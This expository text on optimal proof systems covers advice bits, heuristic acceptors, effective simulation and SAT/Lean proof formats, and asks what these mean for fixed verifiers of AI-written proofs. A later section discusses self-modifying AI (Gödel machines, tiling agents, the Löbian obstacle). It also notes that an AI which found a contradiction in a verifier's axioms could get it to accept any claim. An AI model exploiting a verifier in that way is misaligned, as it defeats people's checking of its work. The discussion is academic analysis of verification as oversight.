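Ilango's theorem guarantees that every theory has a hard sequence but does not construct one. A polynomial-time algorithm that computes hard sequences from proof systems would do so if the sequences were hard for all but finitely many n. Khaniki's definition requires hardness only for infinitely many n, and Ilango is less confident that an algorithm meeting the stronger condition exists.

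For set theory, Ilango proposes the finite consistency statements for set theory with the added axiom that set theory is consistent. This is the 1989 candidate, and he conjectures that their proofs in set theory have exponential length. He also suggests using unproved mathematical statements, which might give some protection even if an optimal system exists. For example, ψ_n could express a bound on how many steps the Collatz procedure takes to reach 1 from any n-bit number. The procedure halves even numbers and replaces an odd number x with (3x + 1)/2. Under the cryptographic assumptions, a successful attack would then amount to a proof of this bound. Ilango knows of no such proof for 128-bit numbers.

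In July 2026 Krajíček restated the construction in terms of theories and gave a shorter proof. If a theory has no short proof of ψ_n, then some nonstandard model of the theory contains both an assignment that makes ψ_n false and a simulator.

Krajíček also points out that the verifier can rely on the message only if every ψ_n is a tautology, and that T, the theory representing what the verifier can prove, cannot prove that every ψ_n is a tautology. If it could, substituting n would give a short proof of each ψ_n, and the sequence would not be hard. The verifier must therefore trust that the formulas are tautologies, and so must the prover if its theory is no stronger than T. If the verifier adds this statement to T as an axiom, the proofs are no longer zero-knowledge relative to the stronger theory.

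This does not undo the protection against attacks, because whether an attack works does not depend on which axioms the verifier accepts. If T proves that a simulator would prevent the attack, the attack still fails after the verifier adopts a stronger theory. However, the verifier must accept an assumption that T cannot prove. In Ilango's example, the assumption is that set theory, together with an axiom stating its consistency, is consistent. Most people who rely on set theory would probably accept this.

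In Krajíček's alternative, the prover and verifier share a random string. They use one part of it to define a generator and the other to choose a string b, and replace ψ_n with the formula stating that b is not a value of the generator. If a suitable hard generator exists, this gives zero-knowledge proofs in the usual sense. But both sides must trust the source of the random string. There is also a tiny probability that b is a value of the generator, and then the verifier might accept a false statement.

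## Weaker requirements under which a best checker exists

The universal checker U, described earlier, runs only other checkers that a fixed theory proves sound. Three changes to the usual definitions each remove the need for such a soundness proof, and an optimal system provably exists under each.

### One trusted bit for each proof length

Advice is extra information given to a program along with its input. It depends only on the input's length and may be hard or even impossible to compute. Cook and Krajíček (2007), in *Consequences of the Provability of NP ⊆ P/poly*, introduced proof systems with advice and showed that one such system, using one bit of advice for each proof length, p-simulates every ordinary proof system.

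The bit tells the checker whether a particular rival is sound, so the length of the proof must determine which rival is meant. This is possible because one can number all triples of natural numbers, so that every length m is the code of exactly one triple (n, e, t). Here n is the length of the rival's proof, e is the number of the rival's program, and t is a time limit. The bit for length m is 1 if no input of length n makes program e output a non-tautology within t steps, and 0 otherwise. In a slightly simplified form, the checker does the following with an input of m symbols:

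1. It decodes m into n, e and t.
2. It reads the bit for m. If the bit is 0, it outputs p ∨ ¬p.
3. If the bit is 1, it runs program e on the first n symbols for at most t steps and outputs the resulting formula. If there is none, it outputs p ∨ ¬p.

The other symbols are padding. Translating a rival's proof only requires adding enough padding to reach the right length. Suppose the rival is program number 3, its proof has 1,000 symbols, and checking that proof takes 1,000³ = 10^9 steps. The standard numbering of pairs gives (a, b) a code of about (a + b)²/2. Applying it twice to code these three numbers gives a length of about 5 × 10^17, which is polynomial in the length of the original proof but far too long to use.

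Each bit is well defined, even if nobody can prove its value, because it depends only on whether any of finitely many inputs produces a non-tautology within a limited number of steps. The system Q_M from the discussion of soundness is a Frege system that also accepts the record of a halting run of M as a proof of p ∧ ¬p. If M never halts, all the bits for Q_M are 1, even if set theory cannot prove that Q_M is sound. If M does halt and the only record of this has 5,000 symbols, the bit for n = 5,000 is 0 once t is large enough. The checker can still use Q_M for proofs of every other length.

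The bits may be hard to compute. A bit that is 0 has a short certificate, consisting of an input on which the rival outputs a non-tautology and an assignment that falsifies that output. Cook and Krajíček note that the bit can therefore be computed in coNP. Confirming that a bit is 1 may require checking all inputs, and there are 2^1000 of them for n = 1,000. If an algorithm could compute the bits in time polynomial in m, the checker could run that algorithm and would be an ordinary p-optimal system. So if no optimal system exists, as conjectured, then no such algorithm exists.

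### Why the bit depends on the length of the proof

Rivals may use advice too. If a rival receives at most c·log n bits of advice for proofs of length n, there are at most n^c advice strings, few enough for the length of the padded proof to specify which one is used. The trusted bit then indicates whether the rival is sound with that advice. Cook and Krajíček's system therefore simulates every system with logarithmic advice, although it uses only one bit itself. Translating a rival's proof requires the right advice, so this is not a p-simulation. *A Tight Karp-Lipton Collapse Result in Bounded Arithmetic* (Beyersdorff and Müller, 2008) proves that for every constant k, some system with k + 1 bits of advice p-simulates every system with k bits.

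Letting the bit depend on the length of the formula is much more restrictive than letting it depend on the length of the proof, though it might seem more natural because complexity theorists usually measure proofs against the formulas they prove. When the bit depends on proof length, a prover can choose among many bits by changing the amount of padding, and can use this choice to select a rival. This no longer works when the bit depends on formula length, because all proofs of a given formula then share the same bit.

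Beyersdorff and Müller give evidence that this difference matters. The Boolean hierarchy consists of all sets formed from NP sets by a fixed number of unions, intersections and complements, and DP is its second level. If a system with one bit for each formula length could simulate every system with one bit for each proof length, then the polynomial hierarchy would be contained in DP whenever it was contained in the Boolean hierarchy. Nobody knows how to prove this implication without assuming such a system, so Beyersdorff and Müller consider such a system unlikely.

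They also show that a more conventional calculus can use the advice bits. Extended Frege p-simulates every ordinary proof system if it is given as axioms a certain set of tautologies that can be recognised in polynomial time with one bit of advice. The axioms can be drawn from the propositional soundness formulas for all programs, padded so that each formula's length identifies the program and the proof length. The bit for that length then indicates whether the formula is a tautology and may serve as an axiom.

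Advice has a similar effect on promise classes. Beyersdorff and Sadowski show that many of these classes have hard problems when a small amount of advice is available. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and the hard problem may itself require advice.

A user of such a checker must trust whoever supplies the bits. A bit that is wrongly 0 only makes some proofs useless, but a bit that is wrongly 1 can make the checker accept a false formula. The user could discover the error by finding a counterexample, but has no feasible way to confirm that there is none. Longer proofs also need new bits, so no finite supply is enough for all proofs. A complete table up to the length in the example above would contain about 5 × 10^17 bits, or about 60 petabytes.

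### Procedures that accept a few false formulas

Hirsch and Itsykson test the rivals on non-tautologies instead of relying on a trusted source. For each length n, let D_n be a probability distribution on the non-tautologies of length n that an algorithm can sample in polynomial time. For example, the algorithm could choose a random assignment and then write down a random formula that this assignment falsifies.

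They consider randomised procedures that are given a formula and a number d, and either accept the formula or run forever. A procedure is correct if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts every tautology.
- If one draws a formula from D_n, the probability is less than 1/d that the procedure accepts this formula more than a quarter of the time.

A larger d allows fewer errors. For any such family of distributions, Hirsch and Itsykson construct an optimal procedure. On any tautology, its median running time is at most a polynomial in d, the formula's length, and the median running time of any other correct procedure at a polynomially larger d. The result holds for every set whose members an algorithm can list, including TAUT.

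Given a formula A of length n, the optimal procedure works as follows.

1. It runs the first few programs on a list of all programs in parallel. The number of programs grows slowly with n.
2. When a program accepts A after T steps, the procedure draws many non-tautologies from D_n and runs the program on each of them repeatedly, for at most T steps each time.
3. If the program accepts too many of these formulas too often, the procedure ignores it. Otherwise the procedure accepts A.

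Levin's universal search could not settle TAUT because a bare "yes" gives it nothing to check. This procedure cannot check the answer about A either, but it can test the same program on formulas that are certainly false. The time limit T keeps the test's running time polynomial in the time the program took to accept A.

Sampling cannot reliably distinguish a program that just meets the error limit from one that just exceeds it, so Hirsch and Itsykson first show how to improve any correct procedure. They run many copies of it with 4d in place of d, and accept when three-eighths of the copies have accepted. On a tautology, half of the copies should accept within the median time. On most false formulas, each copy accepts with probability at most one quarter, so the fraction that accepts almost never reaches three-eighths.

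The improved version wrongly accepts a much smaller share of the formulas. If the limit is 1 per cent, this share is below 0.25 per cent, so 10,000 samples contain on average fewer than 25 wrongly accepted formulas, compared with at least 100 for a program that exceeds the limit. A cut-off at 50 then separates the two programs with high probability.

### Why a prover that chooses its own formulas defeats the test

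The guarantee applies to formulas drawn at random from D_n, but a prover trying to get a false formula accepted can choose the formula itself. If D_n gives equal probability to 2^500 non-tautologies and d is 1,000, the procedure may wrongly accept nearly 2^490 of them, and the prover needs only one. The guarantee does not cover false formulas that D_n never produces.

For example, suppose a program near the start of the list is correct except that it immediately accepts every formula containing a certain pattern, and that one sample in a million contains this pattern. The program will almost certainly pass a test with a limit of 1 per cent. A prover who knows the pattern can get the procedure to accept any false formula that contains it. Running the procedure again with new random choices will probably produce the same mistake. A larger d would expose this program, but the running time grows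 with d, and a pattern that occurs with probability 2^−100 would remain undetected for any practical d.

One could choose D_n to resemble the formulas that a particular prover submits. This works only if the prover does not start submitting different formulas in response, because the distribution must be fixed before the procedure is built.

The optimal procedure also takes only a formula as input and does its own search, so it is compared only with other search procedures. Someone who already has a short extended Frege proof cannot use it to speed up the procedure. Hirsch and Itsykson also define heuristic proof systems, which check a given proof and may make errors of the same kind. They show that every automatable system of this type yields a correct procedure, but leave open whether there is an optimal system among the automatable ones.

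### Translating the formula as well as the proof

An ordinary simulation must prove the same formula as the system it simulates. Pitassi and Santhanam, in *Effectively Polynomial Simulations*, allow the formula to change as well. They point out that this suits programs that test whether formulas are satisfiable, since such programs can process a formula before testing it.

A system P effectively simulates a system Q if there is a translation f, which takes a formula A and a number s, with two properties:

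- An algorithm can compute f(A, s) in time polynomial in |A| + s, and f(A, s) is valid exactly when A is.
- If A has a Q-proof of length at most s, then f(A, s) has a P-proof of length polynomial in |A| + s.

The translation is not given the Q-proof, only a bound on its length.

One example is regular resolution, in which no path through a refutation may resolve on the same variable twice. Some formulas have polynomial-length refutations in resolution but only exponentially long ones in regular resolution. Buss and Yolcu (2024), in *Regular resolution effectively simulates resolution*, remove this difference by giving each variable x many names and adding clauses that make them equivalent. Where the original refutation resolves on x several times along a path, the new one uses a different name each time. If the original refutation has s clauses, n variables and no path longer than h, the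 new one has at most 6hns clauses.

Pitassi and Santhanam's main result is about quantified propositional formulas, which may contain "for all truth values of p" and "there is a truth value of q". For example, ∀p ∃q (q ≡ ¬p) is valid because q can always take the opposite value to p. G₀ is a rather weak calculus for such formulas in which the cut rule, which uses an intermediate result and then removes it, applies only to formulas without quantifiers. Pitassi and Santhanam prove that G₀ effectively simulates every proof system for quantified propositional formulas, so it is optimal in this looser sense. The simulation also translates the proofs efficiently.

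The following translation shows why this is possible. Given a rival S, a formula A and a bound s, let f(A, s) be

if every formula with an S-proof of length at most s is valid, then A.

S is sound, so the condition is true, and f(A, s) is valid exactly when A is. Given an S-proof w of A, we can prove f(A, s) by applying the condition to w and A, verifying by a quantifier-free calculation that w is an S-proof of A, and concluding that A holds. For formulas with all their quantifiers at the front, this proof needs no intermediate results with quantifiers, so a weak calculus is enough.

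This translation does not work for ordinary propositional formulas, because the condition begins with "for every S-proof" and there is no obvious way to express this as a hypothesis in a propositional formula of polynomial size. It is largely open whether extended Frege is much stronger than weaker propositional systems under effective simulation. Pitassi and Santhanam list as an open problem showing, under a natural assumption, that resolution does not effectively simulate extended Frege.

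### What a proof of the translated formula establishes

Effective simulation is a very permissive comparison. Any two automatable systems effectively simulate each other, because the translation has enough time to search for a proof of the formula A. If it finds one, it can replace A with a trivial tautology. So even the truth-table system effectively simulates every other automatable system.

For G₀, the translation has a more serious drawback. A user who receives a G₀-proof of f(A, s) knows only that A follows if S is sound for proofs of length up to s. To conclude that A is valid, the user must also know that S is sound, which an ordinary checker may be unable to establish. If S were unsound, the soundness condition would be false for large s and f(A, s) would be valid for every A, so a correct G₀-proof of it would be no evidence that A is valid. The renaming used for regular resolution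 avoids this problem, because anyone can see that giving a variable additional names does not affect whether a formula is satisfiable.

The looser notion still preserves some information about proof search. If P effectively simulates Q and an algorithm can quickly find proofs, possibly in some other system, for every formula that has a short P-proof, then an algorithm can do the same for Q. Such an algorithm for G₀ would therefore give one for every quantified system, which Pitassi and Santhanam show would imply P = NP. So a weak calculus can be optimal in this sense without making proofs easy to find.

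### Substitutes for a soundness proof

U relies on a proof that each rival is sound. Cook and Krajíček replace this proof with a bit that tells their checker whether a rival is sound at a given length. Hirsch and Itsykson replace it with statistical evidence, which is enough only if the user can tolerate errors on rare formulas. With G₀, the rival's soundness becomes a hypothesis in the formula, so the user must accept a restated claim in place of the original. An ordinary checker has none of these options, since it must establish the original formula with certainty and without outside information. All three theorems are therefore compatible with the conjecture that TAUT has no optimal proof system.

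## What follows for a fixed verifier of AI-written proofs

If a separate program checks every proof that an AI system writes, nobody has to trust the AI system. People have to trust the verifier instead, so one might want to choose a good verifier once and never change it. If no proof system is optimal, as conjectured, some true claims will have much shorter proofs in another system than any proof this verifier accepts. It is less clear whether this matters in practice.

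### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. No proof system for TAUT is optimal, as Krajíček and Pudlák conjecture.
2. The verifier V is a proof system for TAUT, and nobody will ever change it.
3. Some of the claims that people want to check are finite, and a program can translate them into tautologies of manageable size.

Many claims about hardware and software satisfy the third premise, such as the claim that two circuits give the same output for every 64-bit input, or that a program does not crash within 10,000 steps on any 1,000-bit input. One can unroll the program into a circuit and write the circuit as a formula, as with the finite consistency statements.

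By the first two premises, there is a sound proof system Q that V does not simulate. So for every number k there is a tautology A_k that has a Q-proof of some length n_k but no V-proof of length n_k^k + k or less. This means that no polynomial in the length of the Q-proofs of A_1, A_2, ... bounds the length of their V-proofs. By the third premise, these tautologies are among the claims that V is supposed to check.

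This is a deduction from the definition of optimality, and it shows only that Q exists, not how to construct it.

The conclusion is only about the length of proofs. V still accepts only tautologies, and every tautology still has a V-proof. But length matters when proofs have to fit into a computer. Suppose V can handle proofs of up to a terabyte, and an AI system has a one-megabyte Q-proof of a claim whose shortest V-proof is longer than a terabyte. The claim is true, but the AI system cannot give V a proof it can handle. The user cannot distinguish this case from one where the claim is false or the search for a proof failed. A more capable AI system might find V-proofs faster, but it would have the same problem with this claim because no shorter V-proof exists.

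The argument assumes that the verifier reads a finished proof without questioning the prover or making random choices. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed in 1990 that a verifier that can do both needs only polynomial time to become convinced that a formula is a tautology, with a tiny probability of error, even if all written proofs of the formula are very long. But the prover in their protocol must add up values over all truth assignments, and a formula with 1,000 variables has 2^1000 of them.

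### How much the conclusion matters

The hard claims may be of no practical interest. The 1989 theorem guarantees that, for some consistent theory S, V has no polynomial-length proofs that S has no contradiction of length at most n. An engineer checking a circuit has no use for these consistency statements. Designers usually have a reason to believe their circuit works, and that reason may well translate into a short V-proof. The statements do matter to someone deciding whether to trust S as the basis of a new verifier.

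The gap may also be rare. Monroe points out that hardness in this sense means only that, for every exponent c, there are arbitrarily large n for which the shortest proof is longer than n^c. If the shortest proof is long at one n, it must be at least about as long at every larger n, because a proof that a theory has no contradiction of length at most 10^20, for example, is easily turned into a proof that it has none of length at most 10^10. But 10^30 symbols is n³ for n = 10^10 and less than n² for n = 10^20, so the hard stretches could be separated by much longer stretches in which n² symbols are enough. Under Ilango's stronger assumption, that no system is optimal even infinitely often, some family of tautologies is hard for V at all but finitely many sizes.

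Even a gap at every size may be too small to matter for proofs of any practical length. The function n^(log log n), with logarithms to base 10, eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it stays below n² until n reaches 10^100. If V-proofs were longer than Q-proofs by this amount, nobody would notice. If the gap were exponential, it could make V useless for some formulas with Q-proofs of only 100 symbols. Both gaps are consistent with the conjecture.

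On the other hand, even polynomial overhead can be too much. In the earlier worked example, P(T) was optimal, but the translation of a 1,000-symbol proof was about 400 terabytes long. So a proof that some verifier is optimal would not be enough reason to keep it forever. A user who wants a faster verifier has good reason to replace V whether or not the conjecture is true.

### Claims about all inputs

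The claim that a program never crashes on any input covers infinitely many cases, and no single tautology expresses it. A verifier for such claims checks proofs in some theory T. Gödel's theorem rules out a best choice of T, without relying on any conjecture. For example, a program that searches all T-proofs for a contradiction never halts if T is true, but no T-proof of any length shows this. Adding the axiom "T is consistent" to T gives an immediate proof, which a verifier restricted to T would not accept.

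A stronger theory also shortens the proofs of some claims that T can prove. Let T′ be an extension of T that proves a sentence T does not prove. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that, for theorems of T, no computable function bounds the length of the shortest T-proof in terms of the length of the shortest T′-proof.

1. For every sentence φ, T′ has a short proof of "ψ or φ", because it proves ψ.
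2. If T also proves "ψ or φ", the function f limits how long its shortest proof can be. A search through all proofs up to this length would decide whether T proves the sentence.
3. T proves "ψ or φ" exactly when φ follows from T with the extra axiom ¬ψ. The search would therefore decide which sentences are theorems of that theory.
4. The theory is consistent, because T does not prove ψ, and it contains enough arithmetic that no algorithm can decide its theorems. So f does not exist.

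The difference can't be this large for tautologies if V accepts truth tables, because V's proofs are then at most exponentially longer than those of any other verifier.

### Three policies for changing the verifier

Suppose V checks proofs in a true theory T, so a V-proof of a formula A is a T-proof that A is a tautology. The user can choose among three policies.

| Policy | What the user must trust | Largest possible gain on tautologies | New theorems of arithmetic |
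|---|---|---|---|
| Never change V | T | none | none |
| Accept a new verifier only if T proves that it is sound | T | polynomial | none |
| Accept new axioms on outside judgement | T and the new axioms | more than polynomial, if the conjecture is true and someone chooses the right axioms | yes |

If the user requires a soundness proof in T, the gain on tautologies is at most polynomial because P(T) p-simulates every system that T proves sound. A fixed V therefore already offers nearly everything that certified replacements could, and the AI system can translate its proofs instead of installing a new verifier.

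The length of the translated proof is the length of the soundness proof plus a polynomial in the length of the original proof. Krajíček and Pudlák require every verifier to run in time proportional to the length of the proof. Under this requirement, their estimate gives a single polynomial that works for all new verifiers, in the lengths of the original proof, the formula and the verifier's program.

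A series of small steps does not get around the limit. Suppose V certifies a verifier V_1, which checks proofs in a theory T_1, and V_1 then certifies V_2. Assume that T proves the consistency of T_1. A counterexample to the soundness of V_2 would be a formula, a V_2-proof of it and an assignment that makes it false. If one existed, T_1 could verify it by a calculation. T_1 also proves that V_2 is sound, so T_1 would be inconsistent. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that V_2 is sound. The same applies to any further steps, and V p-simulates every verifier in the series.

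For arithmetic there is no gain, because if T proves that the new verifier accepts only true claims of a certain form, then T can also prove every claim the verifier accepts.

Certified replacement can still be useful within these limits. If V needs n³ symbols where a new verifier needs n, a one-megabyte proof replaces one of 10^18 bytes, and the user doesn't have to trust anything beyond T.

### What the old verifier cannot certify

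The bound also implies that if a sound verifier V′ has proofs shorter than those of V by more than any polynomial, then T does not prove that V′ is sound. Anyone who adopts V′ for its shorter proofs must therefore trust its soundness on grounds other than a proof in T.

The user might settle for a weaker guarantee, such as a T-proof that V′ makes no mistake on proofs of up to a billion bits. If V′ is sound, T always has such a proof, because there are only finitely many cases to check. But when the limit is n bits, no polynomial in n bounds the length of these proofs. If one did, we could translate any V′-proof w using the guarantee for proofs of length |w| instead of the general soundness proof, and V would simulate V′ after all.

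### Axioms accepted on outside judgement

The missing trust has to come from elsewhere, for example from mathematicians finding a new axiom convincing, or from decades of using a theory without finding a contradiction. If the conjecture is true, one well-chosen axiom is always enough to shorten some proofs by more than a polynomial amount. Monroe shows that this axiom can be "S is consistent" for some consistent theory S that depends on T. The new verifier can prove by substitution that S has no contradiction of length at most n, whereas V has no polynomial-length proofs of these statements. The new axiom is true even if some of S's own axioms are false.

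If the user accepts a false axiom, whether the verifier is still reliable depends on the claim. For tautologies and for claims that a program works on every input, the new theory only needs to be consistent, because it could prove any counterexample to a false claim. For example, adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" to T gives a consistent theory, by Gödel's theorem, so it proves only genuine tautologies. But it also proves that a search for a contradiction in T will eventually halt, which is false.

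If the new axiom contradicts T, every formula has a proof that the verifier accepts. An AI system that found the contradiction could get the verifier to accept any claim.

The user may also take this risk and gain very little. Suppose T has finitely many axioms and is sequential. By Hrubeš's theorem, there is a true sentence φ that T does not prove even with the added axiom "T is consistent". T still has polynomial-length proofs that adding φ leads to no short contradiction. V then simulates the verifier based on T with φ, by the same argument that turned short consistency proofs into an optimal system.

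Accepting φ is risky because if φ were false, T would refute it and the new verifier would accept everything. In return, accepting φ makes proofs of tautologies at most polynomially shorter.

The user may be unable to tell in advance that the gain will be this small. Monroe adds the axiom "T is consistent" to a theory T that can reason about exponentiation. If the extended theory proved that T has finite consistency proofs for T with φ at every length, it would also prove φ, which it does not. Showing that φ brings little benefit therefore requires even stronger assumptions. Consistency axioms are a more promising choice, since CON^N+ implies that adding "T is consistent" gives a more than polynomial gain.

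### If an optimal verifier exists

The conjecture may be false. In 1989 Krajíček and Pudlák could not rule out that an ordinary Frege system is p-optimal, and nobody has ruled it out since. If such a system is p-optimal, any verifier that simulates Frege systems is optimal. A user who never changed such a verifier would lose at most a polynomial factor, but would have no way of knowing this.

It is also possible that an optimal system P exists but V is not optimal. Then T cannot prove that P is sound. If it could, V would simulate P, and through P every other system, so V would be optimal. Certified replacement therefore never leads from a non-optimal verifier to an optimal one. The user would have to accept P on outside judgement, probably without knowing that it is optimal.

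### AI systems that accept successors by proof

Researchers have studied similar questions for AI systems that modify themselves, where a program has to approve its own replacement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code as soon as it has proved that switching to a particular new program now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. One part of the program interacts with the environment while another searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. The new program can replace everything, including the proof searcher.

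Schmidhuber describes every accepted rewrite as globally optimal, because the alternative of leaving the code as it is includes the option of finding a better replacement later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates this theorem for a related design, assuming that the utility function can be formalized and the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the machine cannot prove from its own axioms that they are consistent. If they are inconsistent, it can prove that any rewrite is useful. The initial axioms therefore need outside judgement, as T does. They should also be true, since consistent but false axioms about the environment could lead to a harmful rewrite.

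Schmidhuber mentions replacing or extending the axioms with theorems derivable from them as one improvement. This is a special case of certified replacement, and the possible savings are even smaller. Any proof that uses the new axioms can instead include their derivations once, so adding finitely many axioms shortens any proof by at most a fixed amount.

The machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber adds that a machine with limited resources must also ignore improvements whose proofs would take more time or space than it has, so the length of proofs limits self-improvement too. He is not worried about the unprovable improvements, because he thinks humans could not do much without a proof either. His argument seems too quick, because mathematicians regularly work with axioms they cannot prove, and accepting a true axiom is one way to exceed the limits of certified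 replacement.

A Gödel machine does not necessarily require a replacement verifier to be sound. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the machine proves statements about the expected value of switching to another program. It might therefore adopt an unsound verifier if the verifier's mistakes were rare and minor enough. The polynomial limit on certified replacement applies only if the machine requires a proof of soundness.

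Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents with a stricter rule. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their draft, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Suppose an agent acts only if its theory T proves that the action will achieve its goal, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent must first prove that the successor's actions will achieve the goal, so it must prove that the successor's conclusions about those actions are true. If the successor also uses T, then T must prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for each possible conclusion φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves φ, so the agent would have to settle every decision of its successor in advance.

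This problem is known as the Löbian obstacle. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an agent can prove that its successor's theory is consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. Each generation in a series of such agents is then weaker than the last. A general guarantee is important because an agent may be unable to foresee what a more intelligent successor will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions.

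*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that an agent cannot even confirm that its reasoning before a modification was sound. One remedy the paper proposes is to bar the successor from acting and use it only as a theorem-proving assistant. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

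An AI system that writes proofs for a fixed verifier V is an assistant of this kind. V checks each proof separately, so nobody has to show beforehand that the AI system reasons soundly, and this remains true if the system is retrained or replaced. The Löbian obstacle returns only when someone wants to replace the verifier.

For tautologies, the obstacle is less serious if the length of proofs is limited. T does not prove that P(T) is sound, but if T is sequential and has finitely many axioms, it has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), by Pudlák's upper bound. T then also has polynomial-length proofs that P(T) makes no mistake on proofs of up to n bits, because a proof of a false formula would lead to a proof of a contradiction that is only polynomially longer. A program based on T could therefore certify a successor of equal strength, one length at a time. If CON^N+ is true, polynomial-length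 proofs are not enough to certify a successor that also assumes that T is consistent.

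## How working proof checkers have been extended

Developers have several times changed what working proof checkers accept, usually to make proofs shorter or faster to check. SAT solvers and the proof assistant Lean are two well-documented cases.

### From resolution to DRAT

A SAT solver takes a set of clauses and looks for an assignment that satisfies all of them. Anyone can check an assignment it finds. If it reports that none exists, the user must trust a large, heavily optimised program unless the solver also supplies a proof. *Exponential separations using guarded extension variables* (2022) explains that most modern solvers essentially search for resolution proofs, so the first certificate formats, from 2003 and 2008, used resolution.

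Solvers soon adopted techniques that resolution cannot easily express. Some of these add clauses that do not follow from the existing ones but cannot make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable. In 2012 Matti Järvisalo, Marijn Heule and Armin Biere proposed a rule that covers all the techniques then in common use. DRAT, a proof format that uses this rule, became the standard after a practical checker appeared in 2014.

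As *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022) defines it, a DRAT proof is a list of clauses to add to the current set or delete from it, and it ends by adding the empty clause. A proof may add a clause C if C contains a literal l (a variable or a negated variable) that passes the following test against every clause D containing the opposite literal ¬l:

1. Join the rest of C and the rest of D into one clause.
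2. Assume that every literal in this clause is false, and set any further literal that some clause in the current set then forces.
3. The test succeeds if this leads to a contradiction.

The rule is safe because any assignment that satisfies the current set but makes C false can be repaired by making l true. This change can only make a clause D false if D contains ¬l. By the test, the old assignment satisfies the joined clause. Since it makes C false, it must satisfy the rest of D, so D remains true after the repair.

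The DRAT rule allows the definitions used in extended resolution. If x is a new variable, a DRAT proof can add the clauses x ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬q, ¬x ∨ p and ¬x ∨ q, which together are equivalent to x ≡ p ∧ q. DRAT therefore has short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas. Haken proved that resolution has no short proofs of these formulas, so resolution does not simulate DRAT.

Conversely, *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables* (2019) proves that extended resolution simulates DRAT and several formats that look stronger. An extended resolution proof can describe each repaired assignment with new variables. In the case above, the new value of l is l ∨ ¬C. The proof then derives the current clauses for the new variables and continues from them. The result also follows from Cook's theorem, because the equational theory PV can prove that such rules are sound.

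Moving from resolution to DRAT shortened some proofs by more than a polynomial factor, but DRAT proofs are at most polynomially shorter than those in extended resolution, a system from the 1960s. That polynomial difference matters in practice. DRAT simulates extended resolution without overhead, but extended resolution may have to rederive many clauses at each step to simulate DRAT.

### LRAT and formally verified checkers

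A DRAT checker has to find the forced literals, which can mean searching through millions of clauses. LRAT, introduced in 2017, adds to the proof the numbers of the clauses that force each literal, in the order the checker needs. This makes the file longer, but the checker can look up each clause instead of searching for it. Deleting the numbers gives back a DRAT proof, so LRAT is no stronger than DRAT.

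An LRAT checker is simple enough for people to prove it correct in a proof assistant. In 2017, Heule showed that the fifth Schur number is 160. This is the largest n for which one can colour the numbers from 1 to n with five colours so that no a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a + b = c. The proof took up two petabytes, and a formally verified checker confirmed it.

### Counting and symmetry

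The main track of the annual SAT competition requires solvers to produce proofs. According to *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022), this requirement excluded solvers that depend on reasoning about parity, counting or symmetry, because there was no efficient way to record such reasoning.

The VeriPB format addresses this by using linear inequalities instead of clauses. For example, p ∨ ¬q ∨ r becomes p + (1 − q) + r ≥ 1. A proof may add inequalities, and divide them and round. In the pigeonhole example with four pigeons and three holes, let a, b and c be the variables for three of the pigeons in hole 1. The clauses that forbid sharing give

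a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1.

Their sum is 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding down gives a + b + c ≤ 1. The same method extends this to all four pigeons, so each hole contains at most one pigeon and the three holes together contain at most three. But adding the four inequalities that require each pigeon to have a hole shows that the holes contain at least four, a contradiction.

S^1_2 can prove that adding, dividing and rounding are sound, so by Cook's theorem extended resolution simulates this part of VeriPB. Counting therefore shortens proofs by at most a polynomial factor compared with DRAT, but that factor determines whether a solver can write its proof in a reasonable time.

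VeriPB's treatment of symmetry may be a larger step. If two pigeons are interchangeable, exchanging them turns any solution into another, so a solver can order all assignments and look only for solutions that come early in the order. VeriPB's dominance rule allows a proof to add a constraint if every solution that violates it can be changed into another solution that comes earlier. There are finitely many assignments, so repeating such changes eventually leads to a solution that satisfies the constraint. This might take exponentially many changes, but the proof doesn't have to list them.

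The halving induction of S^1_2 does not obviously justify this argument. In 2024 Leszek Kołodziejczyk and Neil Thapen showed that VeriPB with the dominance rule simulates G₁, a calculus for quantified propositional formulas that is one level above extended resolution. Researchers expect G₁ to be stronger than extended resolution, though nobody has proved it, so the dominance rule may shorten proofs of some formulas by more than a polynomial amount.

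*Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) measured how long such proofs take to check. Of 1,089 proofs that covered only the symmetry-breaking step, the checker verified 1,058, ran out of time on 2 and ran out of memory on 29. Checking took at most 3.2 times as long as symmetry breaking for three quarters of the instances, and at most 20 times as long for 95 per cent. The solver could solve 84 instances only with symmetry breaking, and the checker verified 81 of the resulting proofs.

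*Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) describes a later extension, made for speed, to a proof format that could already express symmetry breaking. The extension allows auxiliary variables in the definition of the order. Writing the proof then slows the solver by at most a constant factor, and checking is much faster than before.

VeriPB's rules are more complicated than DRAT's, which makes errors in the checker more likely. CakePB, a checker proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4, reduces this risk. CakeML, a formally verified compiler, translates it into machine code. The user has to trust HOL4, the hardware and the statement of what the checker does, but not the checker's source code or an ordinary compiler.

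### Lean's kernel and proofs by computation

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people and AI systems write proofs of general mathematical theorems. Many programs help to construct a Lean proof, but only a small program, the kernel, has to accept the result. Lean's reference manual names three standard axioms:

- Propositional extensionality: two statements that imply each other are equal.
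- Choice: one can pick an element from any nonempty type.
- Soundness of quotients: if a relation links two elements, they become equal in the quotient by that relation.

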